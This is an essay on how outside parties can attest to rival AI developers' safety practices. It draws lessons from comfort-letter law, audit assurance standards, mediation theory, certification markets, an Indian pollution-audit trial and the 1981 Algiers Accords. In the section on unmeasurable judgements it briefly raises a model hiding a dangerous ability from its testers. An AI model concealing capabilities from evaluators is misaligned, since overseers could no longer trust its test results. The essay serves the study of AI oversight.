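# Third-party attestation of rival AI developers' safety practices, and its limits

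## What a third party attests and what it leaves open

Third-party attestation is the practice of having an outsider state, based on evidence, that a claim about someone else is true. Accountants do it when they report on a company's controls, nuclear inspectors when they confirm that a plant's fuel is where the operator says it is, and diplomats when they assure one government that another's offer is sincere. The practice is young in artificial intelligence. The handful of companies that build the most capable systems publish commitments about how they will test and secure them, but keep most of the relevant facts private. A rival deciding whether to match a safety measure, or a government deciding whether to impose one, has to judge those commitments from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more openness would help only so far, because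 many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Rivals and governments therefore need someone to examine the evidence on their behalf and report on it.

An attestation is a third party's statement that a claim about another party is true, based on evidence the third party cites. The attester is the party that makes the statement, the subject is the party it describes, and the relying party is whoever acts on it. If a security firm examines an AI developer and reports to the developer's competitors, the firm is the attester, the developer is the subject, and the competitors are the relying parties.

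A guarantee is a promise to answer for the subject's failure to perform. *Kleinwort Benson Limited v. Malaysian Mining Corporation Berhad* (Wittuhn, 1990) takes lawyers' formula for it from an English textbook, in which the guarantor says to deal with X and "if he does not meet his obligation, I will be answerable". An attestation contains no such promise. If the security firm turns out to be wrong, the competitors may stop trusting it and may even have a claim against it for careless work, but the firm never promised to make good the developer's failure.

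### Sincerity, practice and performance

An attester who states that "this developer protects its models" may be vouching for the developer's sincerity (it means what it says), its practice (it does what it says) or its performance (its actions achieve the promised result).

A hypothetical developer promises to protect its model weights, the numerical values that training produces, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The directors mean the promise. They have approved the money for it, and their private messages match their public ones. An attester who had read the minutes and the messages could truthfully vouch for the company's sincerity. But if an engineering team, late on a project, copies the weights to a server outside the protected network and nobody tells the directors, the company's security practice has failed despite that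 sincerity.

Suppose the engineers do follow the procedure. Two people approve every access, the logs are complete, and no copy leaves the protected machines. An attester who had gone through the logs could vouch for the practice. If intruders then steal the weights through a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's software, everything the attester wrote is still true.

A year without a known theft does not show that a company followed its security procedure, since thieves may not have tried, or may have succeeded without leaving a trace. Following the procedure does not prove good intentions either. A company can follow it because a large customer insists, while its managers plan to drop it when the contract ends.

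A relying party mostly cares about a developer's performance, but an attester can mostly see its practice, which leaves records that an outsider can sample. Part of the performance is still in the future, so it can't be inspected yet. Budgets and private remarks are evidence of the developer's intentions, which can change quickly.

### A letter of comfort in the English courts

In the late 1980s the English courts considered how much a statement of good intentions is worth, in a case with ten million pounds at stake. The Malaysia Mining Corporation had set up a subsidiary, MMC Metals, in 1983 to operate in the London market, with £1.5 million of capital. The subsidiary needed to borrow, and the bank Kleinwort Benson asked the parent company to guarantee the loan. The parent replied that it did not guarantee its subsidiaries' debts and offered a letter of comfort, a document in which a parent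 reassures its subsidiary's lender without taking on the debt. The bank accepted the letter and charged an extra eighth of a per cent in commission.

In the letter, which Wittuhn reproduces, the parent confirmed that it knew of and approved the loan. It said that it would not reduce its stake in the subsidiary until the bank had been repaid or had agreed to continue with new shareholders. It also said that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary was "at all times in a position to meet its liabilities" to the bank, and the two sides later went to court over this sentence. The loan grew from £5 million to £10 million. In 1985 the tin market collapsed and the subsidiary failed with the whole sum outstanding. The parent refused to pay, arguing that circumstances and its policy had changed.

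The trial judge, Hirst J, found for the bank. The law presumes that people who exchange documents in a business deal intend them to bind, and the bank had plainly relied on this letter. He read the sentence as an undertaking that the policy would stay in place while the subsidiary owed anything, and awarded £12.26 million with interest, but he declined to call the letter a guarantee. A guarantor owes a sum that the lender can claim directly, whereas this parent, on his reading, owed damages for breaking its undertaking.

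The Court of Appeal reversed him in 1989. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (Ellinger, 1991) sets out the reasoning of Ralph Gibson LJ, who held that the presumption applied only if there was a promise to enforce, and found none. The parent had written "we will not" about its shareholding but "it is our policy" about the subsidiary's solvency, and he thought the difference in wording mattered. He added that if the policy sentence had been a contractual promise, the parent would hardly have needed the rest of the letter. The earlier refusal to give a guarantee supported this reading. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*, he said both sides knew that a comfort letter could stand for something other than "a legal liability". The parent had stated its policy as of the day it signed, but had not promised to keep it.

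We can learn little about independence from this case, because the company was describing its own policy. The case does show that timing matters, since the parent's statement could be entirely true when made and the bank could still lose its money six months later. If the parent had had no such policy on the day of signing, its position would have been different, because English law has separate remedies for false statements of fact.

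Later in 1989, Rogers J disagreed with this result in a New South Wales case about a company that had backed an affiliate's loan with a similar letter. The company had sold its shares and deliberately not given the bank the agreed ninety days' notice, fearing that the bank would call in the loan and spoil the sale. Rogers J held that the letter did bind the company, and complained that the English approach reduced such documents to scrap paper. Ellinger criticises the English approach for giving too much weight to single words, and Rogers J for seeking a plain business meaning in a text that lawyers had fought over through many drafts. Such a meaning is hard to find because, as an earlier English judge had noticed, businesspeople who cannot agree on a point sometimes deliberately choose equivocal wording and hope that nobody will ever have to interpret it. Giliker's *Taking comfort in certainty*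 sides with the Court of Appeal, partly because French courts, which do enforce these letters, have struggled to say exactly what the signatory owes.

In the Singapore High Court case *Hongkong & Shanghai Banking Corporation Ltd v Jurong Engineering Ltd and Others* (2000), the bank's manual graded letters of this type from 1 to 3 by their wording. A grade 1 letter contained covenants on financial assistance, management control and shareholding, while a grade 3 letter did little more than acknowledge the loan. The bank would send out a grade 1 draft, and the parent company would change a word or two. For example, the parent changed a promise to supply funds immediately on demand into a promise to "endeavour" to do so. The bank marked the letters down to grade 2 in its own files but did not object. When the borrower failed, the judge dismissed the bank's claim for S$8.8 million because he found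 that both sides had been too casual about the wording for either to have thought it binding.

Whenever an attester and its subject negotiate a text, they face the same temptation to settle on wording that both can sign but that may be too vague for anyone to rely on.

### What a guarantee adds

At Locarno in October 1925, Britain and Italy joined Germany, France and Belgium in the *Treaty of Mutual Guarantee Between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (1925). In its first article, published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, the five states "collectively and severally guarantee" Germany's frontiers with Belgium and France. *What's the context* (2015), on the British government's history blog, explains that Britain and Italy had to act against any violation of those frontiers. An attester in Britain's place would only have told France that Germany sincerely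 accepted the border.

Like an attestation, the guarantee had a limited scope. It covered only Germany's western borders. Germany gave no guarantee of its eastern borders, so France compensated by signing separate treaties of mutual assistance with Poland and Czechoslovakia.

The Locarno guarantee failed in 1936, when Germany repudiated the treaty and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither guarantor went to war over it. *Locarno 1925*, by the Foreign Office's historians, quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who called the repudiation the prelude to the Second World War. A guarantee is not more certain than an attestation merely because it promises more, since it still depends on whether the guarantor is willing and able to act when needed. But it does give the relying party a claim to action. France could hold Britain and Italy to an obligation, whereas it could only have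 told a mistaken attester that it had been mistaken.

That extra obligation is why guarantees are hard to get. Ellinger and Wittuhn explain that parent companies began using comfort letters largely because a guarantee has to appear in the guarantor's accounts. An AI company would have stronger reasons to refuse a guarantee, since it would be answering for a competitor it does not control. It is more realistic to ask it for an attestation.

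### How auditors say how sure they are

Accountants have a developed way of telling readers how much they can rely on an opinion. For work other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts, such as checks on sustainability reports or on compliance with a law, the main international standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). IAASB (2026) amended it in connection with the use of outside experts, for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

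The standard uses different names for the same parties. The "responsible party" is the subject, the "practitioner" is the attester and the "intended users" are the relying parties. Its term "attestation engagement" is narrower than "attestation" as used here. It covers only cases in which someone other than the practitioner has already measured the subject against some criteria and the practitioner gives a conclusion on the result. When the practitioner does the measuring, accountants call it a "direct engagement".

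A practitioner can offer either reasonable or limited assurance that an AI developer followed, for example, its own rules on access to model weights. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner tests the controls, samples the records and looks for evidence from outside the company until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low. The practitioner can then state that the developer complied, in all material respects, with the stated criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner might mostly question staff and look for figures that seem out of line, and can state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the developer had broken its rules. Because readers could confuse the two conclusions, a practitioner who gives limited assurance must state that it is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

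Even reasonable assurance is "less than absolute", as the board puts it, because practitioners test samples, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The board breaks the risk of a wrong conclusion into the chance that the subject's account is wrong to begin with, the chance that the subject's own controls miss the error, and the chance that the practitioner misses it too. The practitioner can control only the last of these. The level of assurance is not usually expressed as a number. Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable, and the appropriate level depends partly on how bad the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, since users need more assurance when the consequences are worse. On that reasoning, a few days of interviews would be a poor basis for attesting that a developer has a catastrophic risk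 under control.

The practitioner reports the scope, date and evidence because a conclusion has no fixed meaning without them. The scope includes the criteria. Two practitioners could reach opposite findings about customer satisfaction at the same firm if one judged it by complaints resolved and the other by repeat purchases, and "safe" is at least as open to interpretation. If the practitioner cannot get enough evidence on something within the scope, the standard gives three options: qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows it.

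The date on an attestation report marks when the practitioner's work stopped. The practitioner must respond to facts that come to light later but has no duty to keep looking for them. This is a severe limit for AI systems because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit supports.

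The practitioner summarises the work done so that readers can judge the evidence. Some of that evidence will always come from the subject. The practitioner must ask the subject to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, but a dishonest subject can sign a false confirmation.

### Four questions for each case

Did the attester vouch for the developer's sincerity, practice or performance, and over what scope and period? Who was the attester, and what did it stand to gain or lose by the answer? What could it see, and who decided that? If it was wrong, what were the consequences for the attester and for anyone who had relied on it?

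In the tin loan, the parent vouched for its own policy as it stood on the day of signing. It had full access, but it owned the borrower and wanted the loan to go through. When the policy changed, the parent owed nothing, and the bank was left with a bad debt of ten million pounds.

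## When an attester is believed: interest, access and pay

A relying party usually has some opinion of a developer before any attester speaks. How much the attester's statement should change that opinion depends on how often the attester would have said the same thing if it were false. We can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

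Suppose a company thinks it 60% likely that a competitor keeps a certain security practice, such as having two people approve every access to its model weights. An attester then examines the competitor and passes it. The attester is known to pass 95% of developers that keep the practice. If *f* is the share of the other developers that it also passes, the company's new belief should be:

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × *f*)

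Suppose 60 out of a hundred developers keep the practice, and the attester passes 57 of them. If it also passes 5% of the other 40, that adds two undeserved passes, so 57 of the 59 passes are correct and the company can be about 97% confident that a developer that passed keeps the practice. If it passes 30% of the 40, there are twelve undeserved passes and confidence rises only to 83%. If it passes 90% of them, confidence is 61%, barely above the 60% the company had before the attestation.

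| Share of neglectful developers that the attester passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 7% |
| 30% | 83% | 10% |
| 90% | 61% | 43% |

These figures all concern practice. To extend them to performance, suppose the weights stay safe 70% of the time when a developer keeps the practice and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A pass from the 30% attester then raises the probability that the weights stay safe from 50% to about 61% (0.83 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.20). Complete certainty that the developer keeps the practice would raise it only to 70%.

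### What an honest attester needs to see

The attester that passes 90% of neglectful developers may be honest and have no stake in the result, but see only the documents the developer selects. A developer that neglects its own rules can still write a good policy and prepare a tidy sample of logs.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) describes the same difficulty in diplomacy. Two governments in a dispute each have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight. If a mediator believes what they say and passes it on, they have just as much reason to exaggerate to the mediator. The mediator therefore needs its own information, from research, third parties or an intelligence service.

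A second attester helps for the same reason, provided it examines new evidence. If it also passes 30% of neglectful developers, but its mistakes are independent of the first attester's, a second pass raises the company's belief from 83% to about 94%. The second pass adds very little if both attesters read the same documents.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

Kydd's main subject is the mediator's interest in the outcome. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms after talks with the Russian envoy, Viktor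 Chernomyrdin.

Kydd attributes the difference to what each listener knew about the messenger. Haig sympathised with the British and wanted Argentina to leave the islands, so he had reason to give the warning whether or not it was true. Russia sided with Serbia, so it was unlikely to urge Serbia to give way to an empty threat. Kydd acknowledges another reading of the Serbian case, in which Russia had stopped siding with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

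In his model, one side holds something it wants to keep and does not know whether its opponent would fight for it. It makes an offer, and the opponent either accepts or fights. A more generous offer makes war less likely. Before the offer, a mediator with imperfect information about the opponent's resolve can speak to the side making it. Economists call this cheap talk, because it has no direct effect on either side's payoff and matters only if it changes the listener's mind.

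A mediator who only wants to prevent a war, and doesn't mind who gets what, has a reason to lie. If her clue suggests that the opponent will fight, she says so, and the listener concedes more. If it suggests that the opponent is bluffing, an honest report would lead the listener to concede less and make war more likely, so she still says that the opponent will fight. With the values Kydd uses for his diagrams, his formulas give a 20% chance of war if she honestly reports a probable bluff and about 3% if she lies. The listener knows she has this reason to lie, so he ignores her.

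A mediator who shares the listener's stake in the dispute has a reason to be honest, because needless concessions hurt her too. On the same numbers, and if war would be as bad for her as for him, she tells the truth when she values the disputed prize roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as he does. If she values it less, she wants peace enough to urge needless concessions, and if she values it more, she would tell him to stand firm even against an opponent she expected to fight.

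An attester who knows the opponent well rarely shares the listener's interests. Haig's long association with British officials made him a better judge of whether they would fight, but probably also made him partial to them. An AI developer's former employees and investors are in a similar position, because they know the company from the inside and may still own shares in it.

### Vouching for both sides of a bargain

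Two developers may each be willing to delay a product for more safety testing, but only if the other does too. Each needs to know whether the other will keep its word. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) models this question separately from whether an opponent will fight, and reaches a different answer about bias.

Each party in this model chooses whether to cooperate. Both get a payoff of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses something, and the one that cheats gains an amount known only to itself. If that gain is no more than 1, the party is trustworthy, meaning it would cooperate if it were confident that the other would. If the gain is above 1, it will cheat whatever it expects the other to do. The mediator has some information about each party and privately tells the other whether to trust it.

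If the developers will meet only once, an organiser that only wants them to announce a joint delay will vouch for both, whatever it knows about them. Its assurances are therefore not credible, even if it has no view on the terms. A friend of the first developer can credibly warn it about the second, because the friend does not want it to be cheated. But the second developer should ignore the friend's praise of the first. To be credible to both, a mediator must prefer no deal to one in which either developer cheats the other. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse".

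The two models differ because the earlier one covered only mediators who shared one side's preferences or had none. A mediator who actively prefers a compromise shares with both sides the wish that neither be cheated. A developer that wants a credible report on a competitor should look for such a mediator.

The prospect of future work can keep a mildly biased mediator, or one who only wants agreements, truthful if the parties dismiss any mediator who vouches for a cheat. A strong enough bias still outweighs the loss of that work. Kydd's example is the private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing and told others whether a prospective partner had honoured past contracts.

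This discipline works only if cheating is discovered. A merchant knows when his goods have not arrived, but a company whose competitor quietly skips a safety test may never find out, in which case the attester keeps its reputation. Kydd's model also has a bias towards caution, because a mediator never loses its job by advising distrust.

### Praise and criticism from a competitor

A developer that praises a competitor's security may be sending it customers, so it has little reason to praise falsely. Its praise should therefore count for more than the same words from a supplier or an investor. Kydd mentions an older model of political advice, by Randall Calvert, with the same logic, in which a recommendation that goes against the adviser's known bias is highly informative.

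But sometimes praise also helps the company that gives it. Suppose legislators are considering costly rules for the whole industry, and two developers both oppose them. Each then gains by declaring the other safe. A legislator should treat these statements more like a pass from the 90% attester than one from the 5% attester. Any mutual arrangement invites this suspicion, including the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025.

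A developer's praise for a rival's safety practices is more convincing if the developer risks something on it. A developer that says a competitor has delayed a release, and then delays its own, will lose business if the claim is false.

Criticism of a competitor generally serves the critic. Suppose a rival would find fault with 95% of developers that neglect a practice, but also with 70% of those that keep it. A reader who is 60% confident that a developer keeps the practice should become only slightly less confident, at about 53%, after the rival criticizes it. A fail from the strictest attester in the table would lower that confidence to 7%.

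A rival's criticism can still be valuable if it comes with evidence that others can check. If the rival explains how it got past a competitor's safeguards, a government laboratory can repeat the attack without having to trust the rival. But the rival's motive affects which faults it looks for, so a list of confirmed faults is not a balanced assessment.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

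A paid attester's interest depends on who pays it and for what. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studies a certifier that can learn the quality of a seller's goods and choose how much to tell buyers. He shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

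For example, suppose sellers have goods worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact values, sellers of poor goods have no reason to pay for a certificate. The certifier earns the most by charging 25, which only the sellers with the better half of the goods will pay, so it earns an average of 12.5 across all sellers.

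If the certifier instead publishes only the word "certified" and sells it to every seller, certified goods are worth 50 on average, so buyers pay 50 for them. Buyers assume that a seller who refuses has worthless goods. Every seller is therefore willing to pay up to 50 for the certificate, and the certifier earns four times as much, even though buyers learn almost nothing.

Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But sellers may avoid full disclosure through their choice of certifier. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information buyers get. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that awards pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential.

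This result may not fully carry over to AI safety, because the quality of the goods in Lizzeri's model is fixed before the certifier arrives, while a developer can choose how much to spend on security. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. A certificate that said only that a developer had passed would give it no reason to do more than the minimum.

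One advantage of letting the subject pay is that a missing attestation can be informative. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates that sellers buy with certificates that buyers order. If a seller could have bought a certificate and didn't, buyers can guess that it has something to hide. They learn nothing about the goods from a missing certificate if the buyer was supposed to order the inspection. Similarly, a developer's failure to commission an available security review is informative, unless the developer has another good reason to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets.

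AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals under which governments would license private certifiers and AI developers would choose among them. It suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that the company assessing the risk would have its own capital at stake. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay claims, much like a guarantor, but it would have less reason to worry about harms its policy did not cover. Payment is also an issue for the outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

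### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors had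 presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
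- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and they reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants. The back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

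We can apply the earlier arithmetic to these results if we treat the back-checks as the truth and assume that auditors passed every reading that complied. At the old-system plants, about 56% of readings complied, but auditors also passed roughly 65% of those that did not, so only about two in three of their reports of compliance were correct. With the same share of compliant readings, the new system's auditors would have passed about 12% of the non-compliant ones, and nine in ten of their reports of compliance would have been correct.

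Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The plants with the highest readings, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, made the biggest reductions.

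Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They do have some evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, then jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. That comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

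Gujarat later adopted much of the design. The state's revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* from 3ie, which supported the study.

### When there is no agreed measurement

The Gujarat researchers could tell when an auditor was wrong because the back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. J-PAL, the research centre the researchers were affiliated with, notes that in other settings one generally cannot observe how truthful auditors are.

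Some AI safety practices would allow a similar check. A second team could take the same sample of access records and count how many had two approvals. It is much harder to check a judgement that a model would not hide a dangerous ability from its testers, or that managers would stop a profitable release. If two competent evaluators disagree about such a judgement, there may be no further check that can settle who is right. Paying them to agree with a back-checker could just teach them to guess what the back-checker will conclude. *Outsider Oversight*, which looks at audits in other fields for lessons about AI, lists vague performance standards among the problems auditors have faced.

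Random assignment and central payment would remove an evaluator's reason to please the developer even without an agreed measurement. The trial cannot show how well they would work without back-checks. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another, since without back-checks a plant could more easily pay an auditor on the side. Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had more than thirty audit firms in each year of the trial, but Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing still needs rapid growth in auditor capacity.

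The fall in pollution also depended on what the regulator could do with a truthful report. In the year before the trial, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants at least once. An AI developer that receives a truthful but damning report about a competitor has no such power, although it can refuse to match the competitor's promises.

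## Algeria certifies the release of the American hostages, 1981

In January 1981, Iran and the United States agreed to an exchange in which Algeria would certify that 52 Americans had left Iran. Once it did, Algeria's central bank had to order the division of nearly eight billion dollars of Iranian money. This left much less to anyone's discretion than the arrangement in Gujarat, where the regulator could decide what to do about a truthful audit.

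Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets under American jurisdiction. The two governments had no direct diplomatic communications, according to the Office of the Historian's *Press Release* (2020), so the Carter administration negotiated through various intermediaries. By the end of 1980, Algeria was carrying proposals between Washington and Tehran.

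### Why neither government would go first

Iran could take the money and keep the hostages if the United States unfroze it first, but releasing the hostages first would cause Iran to lose its only hold over a government it regarded as an enemy. Lawsuits in American courts also made it harder for Iran to recover part of the money. Some 380 American companies had sued over cancelled contracts, unpaid debts and seized property, claiming about $3 billion in all. That figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a daily chronology compiled from public reports that the compilers did not verify.

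American promises did not persuade Iran. Tehran radio said that the United States had offered its president's signature as a guarantee, but that Iran would accept neither Carter's signature nor that of Ronald Reagan, who was to replace him on 20 January. Reagan later offered to sign alongside Carter. Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, said that Iran would sign an agreement with Algeria but not with the United States.

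On 19 January the two sides still described the order of events differently, though both were right. Carter announced that the United States would release most of the assets after Iran freed the hostages. Nabavi said that Iran would free the hostages after Algeria verified that the money was in a third country. Under the agreement, the United States would give up control of the money before the hostages left, and Iran would gain control of its share only afterwards.

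### From the deposit to the certificate

The terms are in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the documents that go with it, together known as the Algiers Accords. Each government notified Algeria that it adhered to the terms, and Algeria then declared that the two had made "interdependent commitments". The money went into escrow, which means that a third party holds it until an agreed condition is met. The exchange had four steps:

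1. The United States moved Iranian gold, securities and cash from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks to the Bank of England, which held them in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. When the deposits reached $7.955 billion, the Bank of England told the Algerian central bank, which told the three governments. Iran then had to bring about the hostages' safe departure immediately.
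3. The Algerian government certified in writing to its central bank that all 52 people on a list supplied by the United States had safely left Iran.
4. The Algerian central bank instructed the Bank of England to divide the money.

| Amount | Destination | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $3.667 billion | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Repaying loans to Iran from groups of banks that included an American bank |
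| $1.418 billion | Kept in escrow at the Bank of England | Other debts to American banks, and disputed sums |
| The rest, about $2.87 billion | Iran's central bank | Iran's free use |

The total included about 1.63 million ounces of gold, which the parties valued at $939.7 million. Iran had affirmed that it would pay all its debts, so nearly two thirds of the money went to its creditors or stayed in London to meet their claims.

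Until Algeria issued the certificate, either government could withdraw from the agreement on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the money went back to the United States. If the United States withdrew, Iran could still collect the money by sending the hostages home within the 72 hours. The United States therefore could not avoid paying by cancelling after the planes took off, and Iran could not stall indefinitely while the money sat in London. Any amendment to the escrow agreement needed the written consent of the American government, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and both central banks.

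Even so, the exchange nearly stalled on its last day. The Bank of England was missing a document in which Iran's central bank approved the escrow arrangement. Nabavi also objected to an 11-page appendix, which he said American banks had added to make Iran drop its claims to any assets beyond the $8 billion or so in the agreements. American bankers replied that the appendix was not new. Hours before Algeria had to certify the release, its diplomats in Tehran were still mediating, and they persuaded the Iranians that the appendix did them no harm, according to reports that the Congressional Research Service collected.

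The National Archives' *Foreign Affairs* notes that Iran released the hostages on 20 January, minutes after Reagan took office. The Algerian central bank informed the Bank of England that they had safely departed and told it to send the $3.667 billion to New York, according to *Interlocutory Award* (1986), a ruling by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the court that the accords created for later disputes.

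### What Algeria attested

Algeria certified that 52 named people had safely left Iran. It had sent two airliners and a team of doctors to Tehran, so it did not have to rely on Iranian records. The United States had supplied the names, so nobody could later dispute who counted as a hostage. A false certificate would have been exposed within about a day, when the Americans failed to arrive. In Kydd's model, a mediator who only wants an agreement is not credible about either side's intentions, but even such a mediator could have credibly certified that the hostages had left.

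The United States still took a risk. The Algerian central bank had to give its instructions immediately, so a false certificate could have released the money before anyone discovered that it was false. Algeria would have lost its reputation as an intermediary, but it had not guaranteed to repay the money.

The doctors' work shows how easily people can use an attestation to support claims it doesn't cover. Six Algerian doctors examined the hostages on 19 January and reported that they were in good health. According to Iranian sources quoted in the chronology, Iran also meant to keep the doctors' reports to refute any later American claim of mistreatment. But doctors who examined 52 people in one day were much better placed to judge their condition than to say how the guards had treated them over the previous fourteen months.

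Algeria did not certify that either government was sincere or would keep the promises that fell due later. On 21 January, a U.S. State Department spokesman said that the new administration would have to study the agreements before committing to respect them. The next day, an Algerian official told the American embassy that his government was "deeply concerned" and wanted an explanation. The department replied, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1981), that the administration fully intended to carry out its obligations but was reviewing what they entailed. Algeria could not vouch for the Reagan administration's intentions, which it was itself asking about, but its certificate was still true.

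### The obligations that lasted for years

Once Algeria certified the release, the United States also had to revoke its trade sanctions, withdraw its case against Iran at the International Court of Justice, and bar Americans from suing Iran over the embassy seizure. It had to freeze certain property of the former Shah's family and help Iran trace it. No bank could hold these promises in escrow, so Iran had to trust the United States to keep them after the hostages had gone. Iran was also still waiting for its deposits inside the United States, which press reports put at about $2.2 billion and which the United States had six months to transfer.

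The accords set up the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague for these longer obligations. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three. The tribunal hears claims by companies and individuals, as well as disputes between the governments over whether either has kept the agreement. Its decisions are binding, and the winner can enforce an award against either government in the courts of any country.

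A security account made it more likely that Iran would pay what it owed. As Iran's deposits arrived from banks in the United States, half of each transfer went to Iran and half into the account, until the account held $1 billion. The money could be used only for claims against Iran. Iran then had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. The declaration allowed 30 days to arrange the account, but the agreements with the Dutch banks that held the money date from 17 August, almost seven months after the accords.

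In a case heard in November 1999, the United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that Iran had failed to keep $500 million in the account, even though a bank balance is at least as easy to check as the departure of a plane. According to the tribunal, Iran argued that the balance was sufficient and that it had no duty to add to it. The depositary bank could tell Iran that the balance was too low, but the missing money had to come from Iran. The United States asked to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, which would not require Iran's cooperation.

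Another dispute arose over the $3.667 billion in New York, because the loans cost less to repay than the negotiators had expected. With interest, the surplus had grown to about $485 million by March 1986. The accords specified what would happen to money left in the security account and in the escrow account in London, but not to money left in New York. A draft document would have moved any surplus to London, but Iran rejected it, apparently for other reasons. The United States argued that only a new negotiation could settle the matter. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal disagreed, calling it absurd to keep the money indefinitely, and held that the United States would not have fully met its obligations until the unused money went back to Iran.

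Other promises were harder to judge than either of these. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, Iran claimed that the United States had failed in its duties over the Shah's assets, including by not giving Iran information about them. The United States also pledged that it "is and from now on will be" its policy not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. Tehran radio said that Iran had insisted on "from now on". Those words covered future policy, which the Malaysian parent company's letter had not, but they still gave an intermediary no event to certify. In March 2026 the tribunal registered a case in which Iran accuses the United States of breaking the pledge through attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, sanctions and threats of force, according to the Iranian state broadcaster HispanTV's *Irán demanda a EEUU ante tribunal de La Haya por agresiones*.

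### AI safety practices that lack such an event

Algeria's certification carried so much weight because others could see for themselves that the hostages had left, and because the banks already holding the money had to act on it. It also helped that the departure was complete on a particular day and hard to undo. An intermediary between AI developers would need a safety practice with similar features, and few practices have them.

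Two AI developers could use a similar arrangement to back their promises to publish test results before releasing their next models. Each would deposit money with a bank, which would return it once an outsider certified that the results had been published, or pay it to the other developer if the model was released first. Neither developer would have to trust the other. But the certificate would establish only that the developer had published something, and the tests might still be poor.

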